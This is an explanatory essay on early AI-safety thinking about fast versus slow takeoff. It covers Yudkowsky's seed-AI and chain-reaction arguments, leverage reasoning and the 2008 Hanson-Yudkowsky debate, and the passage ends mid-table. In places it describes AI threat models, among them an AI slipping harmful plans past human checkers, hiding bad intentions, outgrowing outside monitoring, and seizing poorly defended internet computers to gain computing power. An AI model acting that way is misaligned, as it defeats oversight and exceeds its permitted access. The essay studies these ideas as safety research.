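# Why early AI safety research focused on fast takeoff, and how language-model progress compared

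## Takeoff speed, and four reasons to prepare for a scenario

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. From about 2000 to the mid-2010s, most people who wrote about the dangers of advanced AI pictured a small project finding a new design. The resulting AI would start to improve itself, and within days or months it would become a superintelligence, far more capable than any human at nearly everything. General AI ability instead grew over years, through language models that several competing companies kept making larger.

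Whether the gradual growth of language models counts against early AI safety research (work on keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm) depends on what the researchers meant by a fast takeoff and why they chose to work on it. Perhaps they forecast one and were wrong, but people also prepare for things they don't expect, as when a family buys fire insurance.

### Duration, continuity and locality

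The simplest measure of a takeoff is how long it lasts. In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) measured from the first AI near human level to either an AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas or a world where AI does almost all the productive work. They counted days, weeks or months as fast, and years or decades as slow. Writers who expected a fast takeoff often had even shorter times in mind, so the usual range for "fast" runs from hours to months. "Hard takeoff" and "foom" are other names for a fast takeoff. Takeoff speed is separate from *timelines*, meaning how many years pass before human-level AI arrives. Someone can expect a long wait and then a very fast takeoff.

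In 2018 Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend), proposed measuring takeoff by economic growth. This rival definition has caused a good deal of confusion. In his wording, as quoted by AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with a recent norm of around 3%, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth the world economy has known. The definition can also count slow technological development as a fast takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world where AI improves over many years but remains a small part of the economy until close to the end, when output jumps.

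Takeoffs of the same duration can also follow different paths. Progress is *continuous* if each system is only somewhat better than the last. A *discontinuity* is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates both with older technologies. Guns began as worse weapons than crossbows. The arquebus did more damage and was easier to use, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately, and muskets and rifles then gradually improved on it. Powered flight went from impossible to possible in a few years. Hardly anyone was working on it, which let the Wright brothers make several breakthroughs in a row, and an aeroplane is not very different from a glider. With nuclear weapons, the physics sets a threshold. There is no chain reaction until every necessary piece is in place, however many people work on the problem.

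Most technologies, like guns, combine many small inventions. A version that lacks one of them tends to work a little less well, so somebody builds that version slightly earlier. One of the main disputes between believers in continuous and discontinuous takeoff is whether AI resembles guns or bombs in this respect.

Continuous progress can still be very quick. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson modelled takeoff in terms of computing power. He estimated about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year even without discontinuities, and about a 60% chance that it would last less than five years. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them, whether or not anyone had put it to work. These percentages are one modeller's judgement, but the point does not depend on them, because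 a smooth curve can be steep. A discontinuity can also come just before a slow takeoff. For example, a new design might carry machines from far below human ability to human level in a month, and a shortage of chips might then hold them near that level for twenty years.

Early on, Christiano and others used "slow" to describe a takeoff that was smooth, which was misleading. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes this usage. If moderately capable AI comes first and speeds up research, smooth progress may lead to very powerful AI earlier than progress with a sudden jump would.

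Takeoffs also differ in how many projects they involve. In a *local* takeoff, one project outgrows the rest of the world. It may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project or AI to dominate everyone else. A discontinuity makes this easier, but *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* includes a scenario without one. In that scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing, and the front-runner is a year ahead. Spying and leaks cut its lead to six months, but by then progress is so rapid that a six-month lead is equivalent to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution.

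But if the front-runner gets only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares this to two cars with the same strong wind behind them, where the gap between them grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time. So continuous progress can produce a local takeoff only if the leader generates much of the progress itself and keeps it secret. A discontinuity need not stay local either, because a laboratory might publish its breakthrough and fifty others might copy it within weeks.

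Much of the literature does not separate the speed of takeoff from its smoothness and the number of participants. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), for example, opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm. This contrast involves all three. The early picture of takeoff was fast, discontinuous and local, but events could confirm one of these features without the others.

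### New designs and larger models

Improvements also differ in whether they come from a new architecture or from scaling. An AI system's *architecture* is its basic design: the operations it performs on its input and how information passes between its parts. *Scaling* keeps the design mostly the same but gives the system more computing power, training data and parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Replacing an aircraft's propeller engine with a jet engine is like changing the architecture, while fitting a bigger propeller engine is like scaling.

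A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It answers a question by writing a likely continuation, and the same ability lets it translate, summarise and write computer code. The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, notes that the performance of such systems improves predictably with more computing power and data.

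This matters for takeoff because a new architecture may start as one person's idea, and it can be cheap to try and invisible to outsiders, which suits a sudden and local takeoff. Scaling, by contrast, usually takes a lot of money and proceeds through intermediate sizes that rivals can observe and imitate. These are only tendencies. Many new designs bring modest gains, and a larger version of an old design might cross a threshold that nobody foresaw.

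Early writers mostly expected the decisive step to be a matter of design. They usually imagined a *seed AI*, designed to start below human level and reach superintelligence by rewriting itself. The expectation that new insights would matter most lasted a long time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that did much of the early work on AI risk. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reproduces an illustration of the disagreement by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, which he called an unfair caricature. Two people who know no nuclear physics argue about how powerful a future atomic bomb will be, one picturing an improved version of TNT and the other a small Sun.

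### Reasons for working on a scenario

The simplest reason to work on a scenario is a **forecast** that it will probably happen. Such a forecast can be reasonable even if it seems too pessimistic at first. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking the plans of an AI that wants to slip a harmful one past them. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible plans are harmful, the checkers should expect the AI to succeed, because it is searching for one they will miss. Assuming the worst in this case is a forecast, because it predicts what an opponent will do.

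Yudkowsky (2001) gives two other reasons in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length treatment of how to build a benevolent AI. In a passage that Bensinger reproduces in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, he compares planning for AI to planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will come, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to think like the engineer. He thought they should lean towards discussing an independent AI with advanced nanotechnology (the power to build things atom by atom) rather than one that manages traffic under human supervision, because a design that stays safe with such power will probably also stay safe when managing traffic.

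This is a **conservative design assumption**, which means designing for the hardest case, regardless of its odds, so that the method also works in easier ones. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that cryptographers do this when they assume an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody is listening. The approach depends on the easier cases being easier versions of the same problem, as when a minivan crosses a bridge built for tanks. A safety method designed for an AI that rewrites its own code may not be of any use for an AI with a quite different internal design.

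Yudkowsky then argued from the **stakes**. An AI with strong nanotechnology could affect billions of lives and the whole human future, while a traffic controller could affect a few million drivers and pedestrians. This argument would hold even if a solution for the powerful AI were no help with traffic control.

Finally there is **leverage**, which is how much difference a unit of work makes if a given scenario is the true one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended that safety researchers focus on fast takeoff for this reason. A slow takeoff would give many more people time to notice the problem and join in, so a fast one would leave less safety work in total and each early contribution would count for more. The reasoning fits in one line:

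value of work = probability × difference the work makes

The value of preparing for a scenario depends on how likely the scenario is and how much good the work would do if it happened. Preparing for a scenario one-fifth as likely as another is therefore still the better choice if the work would do more than five times as much good there. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses the same two factors for the related question of timelines, and calls the second one leverage.

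The difference that work makes is roughly the amount it changes the odds of an outcome multiplied by the stakes. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover, in which AI seizes control from humans, would be worth 30–50% more if AI research were fully automated by 2035 than if it were fully automated by 2027. At the top of that range, cutting the takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points in the earlier case would do as much good as cutting it by one point in the later case. High stakes alone are not enough, because work on a disaster that nobody can prevent has no leverage.

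How much alignment research can improve the odds of success depends on what those odds already are. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success, *p*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the research progresses. Its slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when success is either 1% or 99% likely. The same small advance therefore raises *p* about twenty-five times as much at even odds as at either extreme. This means an optimist should work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, and a pessimist on scenarios that are better.

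The expression also treats the probability as fixed, which is reasonable for most technical research. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord called it a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when making decisions that might speed up or slow down a takeoff.

Of the four reasons, only the forecast is a claim about what will happen. Shlegeris credits the researcher Mary Phuong with separating two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to focus on the worlds where they do. The distinction affects how people should answer someone who calls their scenario far-fetched. A forecaster has to disagree and argue about the odds. A researcher who has made a conservative design assumption can agree and carry on, because the solution should work in milder conditions too. A researcher who reasons from leverage can also agree, up to a point, but the value of the work still depends on the scenario's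 probability multiplied by that leverage. If the probability is small enough, the work isn't worth doing even when the leverage is high.

In practice, people slide from one kind of reason to another. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, warned against confusing "acting as if" something will happen with believing it will. A person may also hold several of these reasons at once. A few pages before the toll-bridge passage, Yudkowsky wrote that AIs might improve enormously past the human level, and very quickly by human standards, which is a claim about the world. Bensinger quoted the bridge passage with approval and added that he considered extreme disaster very likely, not just a tail risk.

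How much gradual progress in language models counts against the early focus on fast takeoff depends on which of these reasons motivated it. If researchers mainly expected a fast takeoff, the years of gradual progress are direct evidence against their forecast. If they chose the scenario because their work would have more leverage there, a slow takeoff would not refute that choice, just as a year without a fire does not refute the decision to buy insurance, but they would still need to defend their estimates of the odds and the expected benefit. If they were designing for the hardest case, the test is whether their methods worked on the AI that companies built.

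## Seed AI and the expected sudden jump, 1965 to 2007

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI might quickly surpass human ability. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later quoted this passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good also wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that people would build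 one within the twentieth century.

This argument implies that machines would keep getting smarter, but not how quickly. If each machine needed ten years to design a slightly better successor, the explosion would take centuries. Good also thought that designers would need more than bigger computers to set it off. They would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He offered a theory of how the brain physically stores memory and meaning, which modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of cell assemblies, groups of brain cells that come to act together.

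### An AI that starts small

Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that is already smarter than every human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), wanted to start with a much less capable machine, a seed AI with just enough ability to work on its own program.

Yudkowsky defended this idea in September 1998 on a mailing list for the Extropians, enthusiasts for future technology. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he predicted that a seed AI would develop in "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He argued that if the AI made itself slightly more intelligent, it would also become slightly better at improving itself. Either that extra ability would be enough to find the next gain, and the process would continue, or the AI would be stuck until people added more code or computing power. A slow, steady climb would need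 something in between, and Yudkowsky thought the process was too unbalanced for that. He allowed, however, that the AI might run slowly enough for people to watch a snap in slow motion.

He also thought earlier kinds of progress were a poor guide to seed AI, because a seed AI would improve itself, while in the earlier cases one thing improved another. Evolution made people more intelligent, but more intelligent people did not make evolution work better. Even if people took control of their own genes, the feedback loop would still run through two different things.

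Yudkowsky guessed that the first serious bottleneck would come after the AI had learned to optimise its code but before it reached human intelligence, and that the AI would get past it through an ability he called "architecture", meaning skill at design. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat whose heuristics, or rules of thumb, could modify themselves. He fully expected a long period before the breakthrough in which people added computers and fiddled with the code. Years of slow progress would therefore not have contradicted his prediction.

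He took his evidence from the history of AI, which he saw as a few big successes among many failures. He made an exception for fields such as speech recognition, where the principles were right and only computing power was missing. Progress in those fields could be slow and gradual.

The weak step is the assumption that there are only two outcomes. A process can sustain itself for a while and then run down, for instance because the AI finds the easy improvements first, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in the same exchange. Yudkowsky said he wasn't certain. When Hanson asked what he was relying on, if not comparisons with other kinds of growth, he replied in effect that he was explaining how he thought his own design would work, so the forecast depended on how good that design was.

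Yudkowsky described that design at length in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He regarded a mind as a system of specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body, which stops working altogether if the heart is removed. He arranged the parts of a mind in five levels. From lowest to highest, they are program code, sensory modalities such as sight, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation, in which thoughts combine to work on a problem.

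Evolution has trouble building systems like this because it can't plan. Yudkowsky imagined an eye that needs five genes, each present independently in 20% of a population. Only one animal in 3,125 would have all five, so a complex organ has to evolve through steps that are each useful when they appear. A human designer can plan several new parts and install them together.

He therefore expected AI to develop in a different order from human intelligence. Human ancestors evolved very complicated brains before they had general intelligence, which came too late to help build the rest. An AI project would more likely begin with a crude version of the whole system, a "complete but imbecilic mind", and use its intelligence, however weak, to help build the next version.

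The design might hardly work at all with a vital part missing, so its abilities could appear suddenly once it was complete. But Yudkowsky expected the first complete version to have only modest intelligence. He thought the great leap would come later, when the AI used that intelligence to rewrite itself.

Most of the work before that point was understanding intelligence. Yudkowsky blamed AI's past failures on a search for one simple principle behind intelligence, which he called "physics envy". Among the tools he said people had mistaken for a general solution were neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. He granted that, given enough computing power, such a network could learn to solve any problem where small changes lead gradually towards an answer, but he called this "generic" rather than general intelligence. He thought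 that knowing brain cells somehow produce intelligence was no more useful to a designer than knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms.

Self-rewriting also determined what safety work would have to involve. A programmer can correct an ordinary program repeatedly, but a seed AI would make most of the later changes itself, possibly including changes to its goals. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky therefore separated three tasks: getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, building one that can learn what is right, and building one that wants to learn it. He thought only the third was unique to safety work, because it had to ensure that the AI would keep accepting correction as it changed. An AI that wanted to be benevolent could use its growing intelligence to find and fix its programmers' mistakes.

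### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky soon gave up on this design. In his 2008 essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traced his change of mind to the moment he fully understood the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that searches out particular results among many possible ones, as natural selection does. He later called everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete. He still thought the 2002 theory was a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved, but no longer considered it useful for building an AI.

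He no longer had the design, but he still expected a sudden jump. In June 2006 he circulated a draft of a new paper, which he described as the standard introduction to the subject from then on, and asked people to redirect links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it. Oxford University Press published the paper in 2008 in a volume on global catastrophic risks.

In 1998 Yudkowsky told Hanson that this was no time for reasoning by analogy. But in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he relied on what he described as a loose analogy to the first nuclear reactor. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from the atom as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the reactor by stacking uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

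A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The average number of neutrons from one split that cause another is called *k*. The reaction keeps going if *k* is at least 1 and dies out otherwise. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. The crew finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December 1942, with cadmium rods in place to absorb neutrons and hold the reaction down. The next day Fermi had the last rod drawn out in small steps, and after each one the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another foot and correctly predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing.

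For AI, *k* becomes the average number of further improvements that one self-improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky compared a *k* of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006. One initial improvement leads to *k* more, these lead to *k*² more, and so on, so the total is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If *k* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*). When *k* is 0.9994, that is 1/0.0006, or about 1,667 improvements, after which the AI is effectively stuck. When *k* is 1.0006, the total has no limit. Each round is 0.06% larger than the one before, so the size of a round doubles about every 1,156 rounds. The two totals grow as follows, counting the initial improvement as the first round.

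| Rounds | Total improvements if *k* = 0.9994 | Total improvements if *k* = 1.0006 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 | 97 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 752 | 1,370 |
| 10,000 | 1,663 | about 670,000 |

After 100 rounds the two processes are hard to tell apart. After 10,000, one has almost stopped and the other has grown about 400-fold, yet their values of *k* differ by only about an eighth of one per cent. Fermi's crew crossed the threshold by adding uranium slowly and steadily, and Yudkowsky argued that steady work on AI could take self-improvement across a similar one. This argument is a more precise version of his either/or from 1998.

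The length of a round isn't part of the series. If a round lasts one second, the size of a round doubles in about 19 minutes, but if a round lasts a week, doubling takes 22 years. Yudkowsky therefore needed a separate argument that takeoff would take hours or days. He warned against using the pace of AI research to judge how fast a finished AI would change. He compared AI to Fermi's nuclear pile, which took years to achieve but, once it existed, ran at the speed of nuclear reactions. A working AI would similarly run at the speed of transistors. He estimated that the laws of physics would permit a brain a million times as fast as a human one, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years in eight and a half hours.

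Most experiments and factories would still run at their usual pace, which might hold the AI back. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with so much time to think would therefore look for the shortest route to fast tools of its own. He thought the most likely tool was molecular nanotechnology.

The series also keeps *k* constant. If good ideas become harder to find, *k* will fall as the AI improves, and may drop from above 1 to below it. Growth would then slow down even though the original measurement was correct.

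The reactor also gave more warning than the comparison with AI might suggest. A single starting event leads to a total of 10 events when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Fermi could watch the radiation settle at a higher level each time the rod moved, and he had already calculated roughly where the threshold was. AI researchers had no comparable measurement or theory in 2006. Yudkowsky saw this as a reason to start safety work early, because he didn't think people could count on warning far in advance and he expected the mathematics to take years.

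### Human brains and large computers

Yudkowsky thought AI could also make a sudden jump without a chain reaction of self-improvement, while people were still doing all the improving. His evidence was human evolution. Natural selection had favoured cleverer human ancestors more or less steadily for millions of years, and their brains had grown gradually. Then, some tens of thousands of years ago, their intelligence seems to have crossed a threshold, and people went from caves to skyscrapers in a very short time by evolutionary standards. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, the front region that does much of the planning.

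If a modest change in the brain can have such large effects, a modest change in an AI might too. But this is only one case, and tens of thousands of years is short only by evolutionary standards. It gives some support to the idea that what a mind can achieve may jump suddenly, but very little to the idea that the whole change would take days.

Yudkowsky mentioned a third way progress could look sudden. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein are very close together, though people tend to put them at opposite ends. An AI could improve at a constant rate and seem stupid for years, because it couldn't speak fluently or write a scientific paper, and then pass from below the idiot to above Einstein in about a month. This would be a fast takeoff without any discontinuity. Yudkowsky didn't find this exact scenario plausible, mainly because he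 didn't expect self-improvement to proceed at a slow, constant rate.

Larger computers had only a small part in his account. He thought it very questionable to treat them as what makes AI possible. He said people who talked about the future of AI dwelt on hardware because its progress is easy to plot on a graph, unlike progress in understanding intelligence. He proposed thinking about the minimum understanding that researchers need to build AI, which falls as computers improve. Natural selection is the extreme case, because it produced human intelligence with no understanding and an enormous amount of trial and error.

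He left some room for computing power to substitute for insight, a route that language models later came much closer to following. He described a prototype that impresses investors, attracts $100 million and gets a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would produce nearly a thousand times as much intelligence, but admitted that such a doubt is not reliable without a calculation behind it. He took the comparison with chimpanzees to suggest that software matters more than hardware, and also that a small increase in hardware can support a large improvement in software.

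He objected to that route because it was dangerous. Extra computing power makes it easier to build an AI by combining methods that nobody understands well, and he saw no obvious reason why it should make the AI any safer. Moore's law, the regular increase in the number of transistors on a chip, was therefore making a disaster easier to cause. He didn't think controls on supercomputers would stop AI development, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". Enriching uranium takes large, visible plants, but the raw materials for AI were already in people's watches and dishwashers, and only the knowledge was missing.

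This view of hardware fits the early picture of a small project, and it made solving the safety problem seem practical for a small group too. Yudkowsky thought raising $100 million for a project would be hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

### Forecast, stakes and caution

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed 2010, and preferably 2005, as the target date for completing the project. He described the target as the probable deadline for getting there before other, more destructive technologies, not as the most likely date. He warned that people could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. These dates were planning targets, so it would be a mistake to score them as failed forecasts of when AI would arrive.

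The deadline was based on a forecast, though. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, later reviewing Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, noted that until at least 1999 Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology to appear suddenly, no later than 2010, and to cause human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this expectation was a large part of the case for founding the institute. The institute's first aim was to build a benevolent superintelligence quickly enough to deal with nanotechnology.

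By 2001 his reasons for assuming a fast takeoff were on paper. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky drew up a table of assumptions that count as conservative for someone predicting the future, next to those that count as conservative for someone designing a safe AI. In simplified form, its main rows are these:

| Subject | Conservative when predicting | Conservative when designing |
|---|---|---|
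| Self-improvement | Slow, and dependent on people or real-world tests | Rapid and self-directed |
| Ability needed to begin | Close to human intelligence | No general intelligence needed |
| Takeoff | Slow, lasting months or years | Hard, lasting weeks or hours |
| Power | The AI needs human cooperation | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology |
| Mistakes | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version must have no irrecoverable errors |

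Yudkowsky counted a takeoff of months as slow and had a faster one in mind. Cotton-Barratt and Ord later counted a takeoff of months as fast.

He didn't have to believe anything in the table's right-hand column, and he didn't believe all the hard cases he designed for. For example, he expected the first AI to run on orderly hardware, with several identical processors sharing the work, but he still thought it fair to require that a safety method work on irregular, radiation-damaged chips. But if the program that started the takeoff were stupid enough, he was not sure that any amount of training could give it lasting values. It is always possible, he wrote, to choose assumptions so conservative that the problem can't be solved.

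He then put numbers on the argument from stakes. The billions of lives at stake with the nanotechnology AI are roughly a thousand times the few million at stake with the traffic controller. On a simple count of lives, a 0.1% chance of the first therefore deserves as much weight as a 100% chance of the second:

0.001 × billions of people ≈ 1 × millions of people

Yudkowsky said he was not a strict utilitarian of this arithmetical kind. He wanted only the qualitative lesson that people should weigh the stakes as well as the odds when they choose what to prepare for. This argument is close to leverage reasoning, but it leaves out how much the preparation would help. The two calculations agree only if the same amount of work reduces the danger by the same proportion in both cases. If the powerful AI were a thousand times harder to make safe, the advantage of preparing for it would disappear.

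He pictured an extremely rapid takeoff partly because it was the conservative assumption and the outcome with the highest stakes, and also because he thought it was "actually the most likely scenario". He explained this in the section after the 0.1% example, which on its own might suggest that he thought a fast takeoff was a remote possibility and worked on it because of the stakes.

It is hard to tell which reason matters most when they all support the same scenario, but they support different assumptions about the number of AIs. A second table in *Creating Friendly AI* lists a single AI as the easier assumption and many AIs with different goals as the harder one, because one bad AI among millions could do severe damage. A scenario built only from hard cases would therefore have included many AIs. Yudkowsky assumed one by default, and he justified this by how he expected self-improvement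 to work. So at least the local takeoff in his scenario came from a forecast.

The second table also shows how difficult it is to identify a single hardest case. It lists neural networks that can't inspect themselves as easier, because they would lack the skill to rewrite their own goals. An AI whose thinking people can't read is listed as harder, because it could hide bad intentions. A real system might have both properties. A safety method for an AI that understands and edits its own goals would not automatically work on one whose goals neither people nor the AI can find.

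Five years later, Yudkowsky again gave several reasons for assuming that an AI's intelligence might jump by an arbitrarily large amount. He still called this the conservative assumption, and he still thought large potential jumps were probable in the real world. He also gave a new reason, that the assumption discourages people from proposing to build AI without really understanding it.

He had in mind researchers who hoped to control an AI from outside, for example by watching it closely and rewriting it if it misbehaved, or by training it with a reward button that only the programmers could press. These methods work only if people are stronger or cleverer than the AI. Researchers who assume the AI might leap far beyond them can't rely on such methods, and have to build an AI that, from the start, doesn't want to harm anyone. Someone could accept this reason for assuming a jump while doubting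 that one was likely, because it concerns how the assumption affects researchers rather than how AI will behave.

By 2006 Yudkowsky's forecast had become more guarded. In 2001 he had called an extremely rapid takeoff the most likely scenario. Now he called large *potential* jumps probable, and he pointed out that a benevolent AI might be able to improve very quickly but choose to grow at a slower, more manageable pace. He also declined to give narrow confidence intervals. He was still making a claim about likelihood, and nowhere in the passage did he suggest that a jump was improbable but worth preparing for.

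He briefly considered the opposite assumption. He wrote that if he ever found a field where assuming slow improvement was more cautious, he would demand a plan that didn't fail catastrophically when an AI stayed near human level for years or longer. He offered this as a hypothetical to show that his rule about caution could support either assumption, and did not make it a requirement for his own work on AI.

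## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In November and December 2008, ten years after their exchange on the Extropians' mailing list, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI again, this time in public posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson was by then an economist at George Mason University. MIRI later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

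Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be thinking about how to make it friendly. He thought their largest disagreement was over whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky replied that I. J. Good deserved the credit for the idea, but he did not correct the guess or give a figure of his own. He had just explained that his theory could support only loose, qualitative conclusions.

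Hanson also expected a fast takeoff. He divided the past into eras of steady growth that began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, with growth in each era much faster than in the one before. He used the earlier transitions between eras to estimate that the next would take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. An economy that doubles every month is about 4,000 times as large after a year. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky observed that Hanson objected to the word "local" in his scenario, while most critics objected to "fast".

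### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements secret and use them to make still better tools, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson granted that with so much to gain, an investor might back UberTool on a very small chance of success. But he asked what would persuade the investor that the chance was even that high. He argued that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

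Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. He then led a skilled team that built much of what he had described. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought the team came closer than anyone to carrying out UberTool's plan. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

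Engelbart's failure is weak evidence by itself, since a team can lose its funding for many reasons, so Hanson's argument depends more on his explanation of it. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. He argued that a useful tool takes a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In a 2010 post included in the book, Hanson made the same point about cities. He wrote that nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than all the others, because a city works well by getting many details right. He thought that minds also improve gradually.

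Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead of the world. He thought the feedback was too weak. Suppose Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is fighting the typewriter. A word processor he expected to make people 20% more productive would then make them only 2% more productive, because the hard part, thinking of good sentences and arguments, happens in the brain. Engelbart's team also depended on progress made elsewhere. If a company produces only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own research speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%. Yudkowsky wrote that things would have been different if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

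Hanson objected that many innovations let people deliberately change something they previously had to accept, and that each one makes further growth easier. He asked why only changes to the design of a mind should count as recursive.

### Why an AI might be different

Yudkowsky based his answer on his idea of optimization. He measured the power of a mind, or of natural selection, by how small a target it could hit among a vast number of possibilities. Shuffling the parts of a car at random will almost never produce a vehicle, so a process that reliably produces cars is powerful. How quickly such a process makes progress depends on how many good improvements are within reach, how many resources it has for finding them, and how efficiently it uses those resources.

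Even a steady search can produce sudden results. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky described three ways this could happen. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one. For example, farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records led to writing. In a cycle, a step's output feeds back into the same step, as in a nuclear chain reaction. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He acknowledged that cascades seem very hard to predict, and said self-improvement could not be as regular as a chain reaction because a program has to invent a new improvement each time.

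Yudkowsky thought recursion mattered most. Natural selection designed the human brain. People used their brains to develop methods such as science, used science to learn how gravity works, and used that knowledge to design bridges. But a better bridge does not change the design of the brain. If a programmer asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories than the one the AI itself uses, and the AI finds one, it can install the solution in itself and work on the next problem with a better mind. Science and firms that improve their tools have never had this kind of feedback, because the brains doing the work stay much the same.

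Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A $100 bond that pays $10 a year earns $500 in fifty years if the owner spends the interest. If the owner can reinvest every payment at the same rate, the total interest is about $11,600.

However, feedback alone is not enough to keep improvement going. An optimizing compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run one on itself. Yudkowsky supposed that the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, which gives it time to find a few more savings. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. EURISKO, Lenat's self-modifying program from the 1980s, got further. It became champion of Traveller, a space-war game, without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped producing new ones, and Lenat could not get it going again.

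Yudkowsky concluded, as he had in 1998, that a self-improving AI would either stall, like these programs, or explode. A gradual takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a narrow keyhole. He expected the explosion to take weeks or hours and to produce advances that would take people decades. It would probably start when the AI could do AI research as human researchers do. It might also start when a slowly improving AI suddenly got far more computing power, for instance by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet.

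The keyhole may be wider than this suggests. Let *y* be an AI's ability, and suppose that it grows at the rate *y*ᵖ. When *p* is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast. When *p* is smaller, it still improves faster than before, but less than twice as fast. Starting from an ability of 1, the results are:

| Time | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
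| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | infinite already at time 2 |

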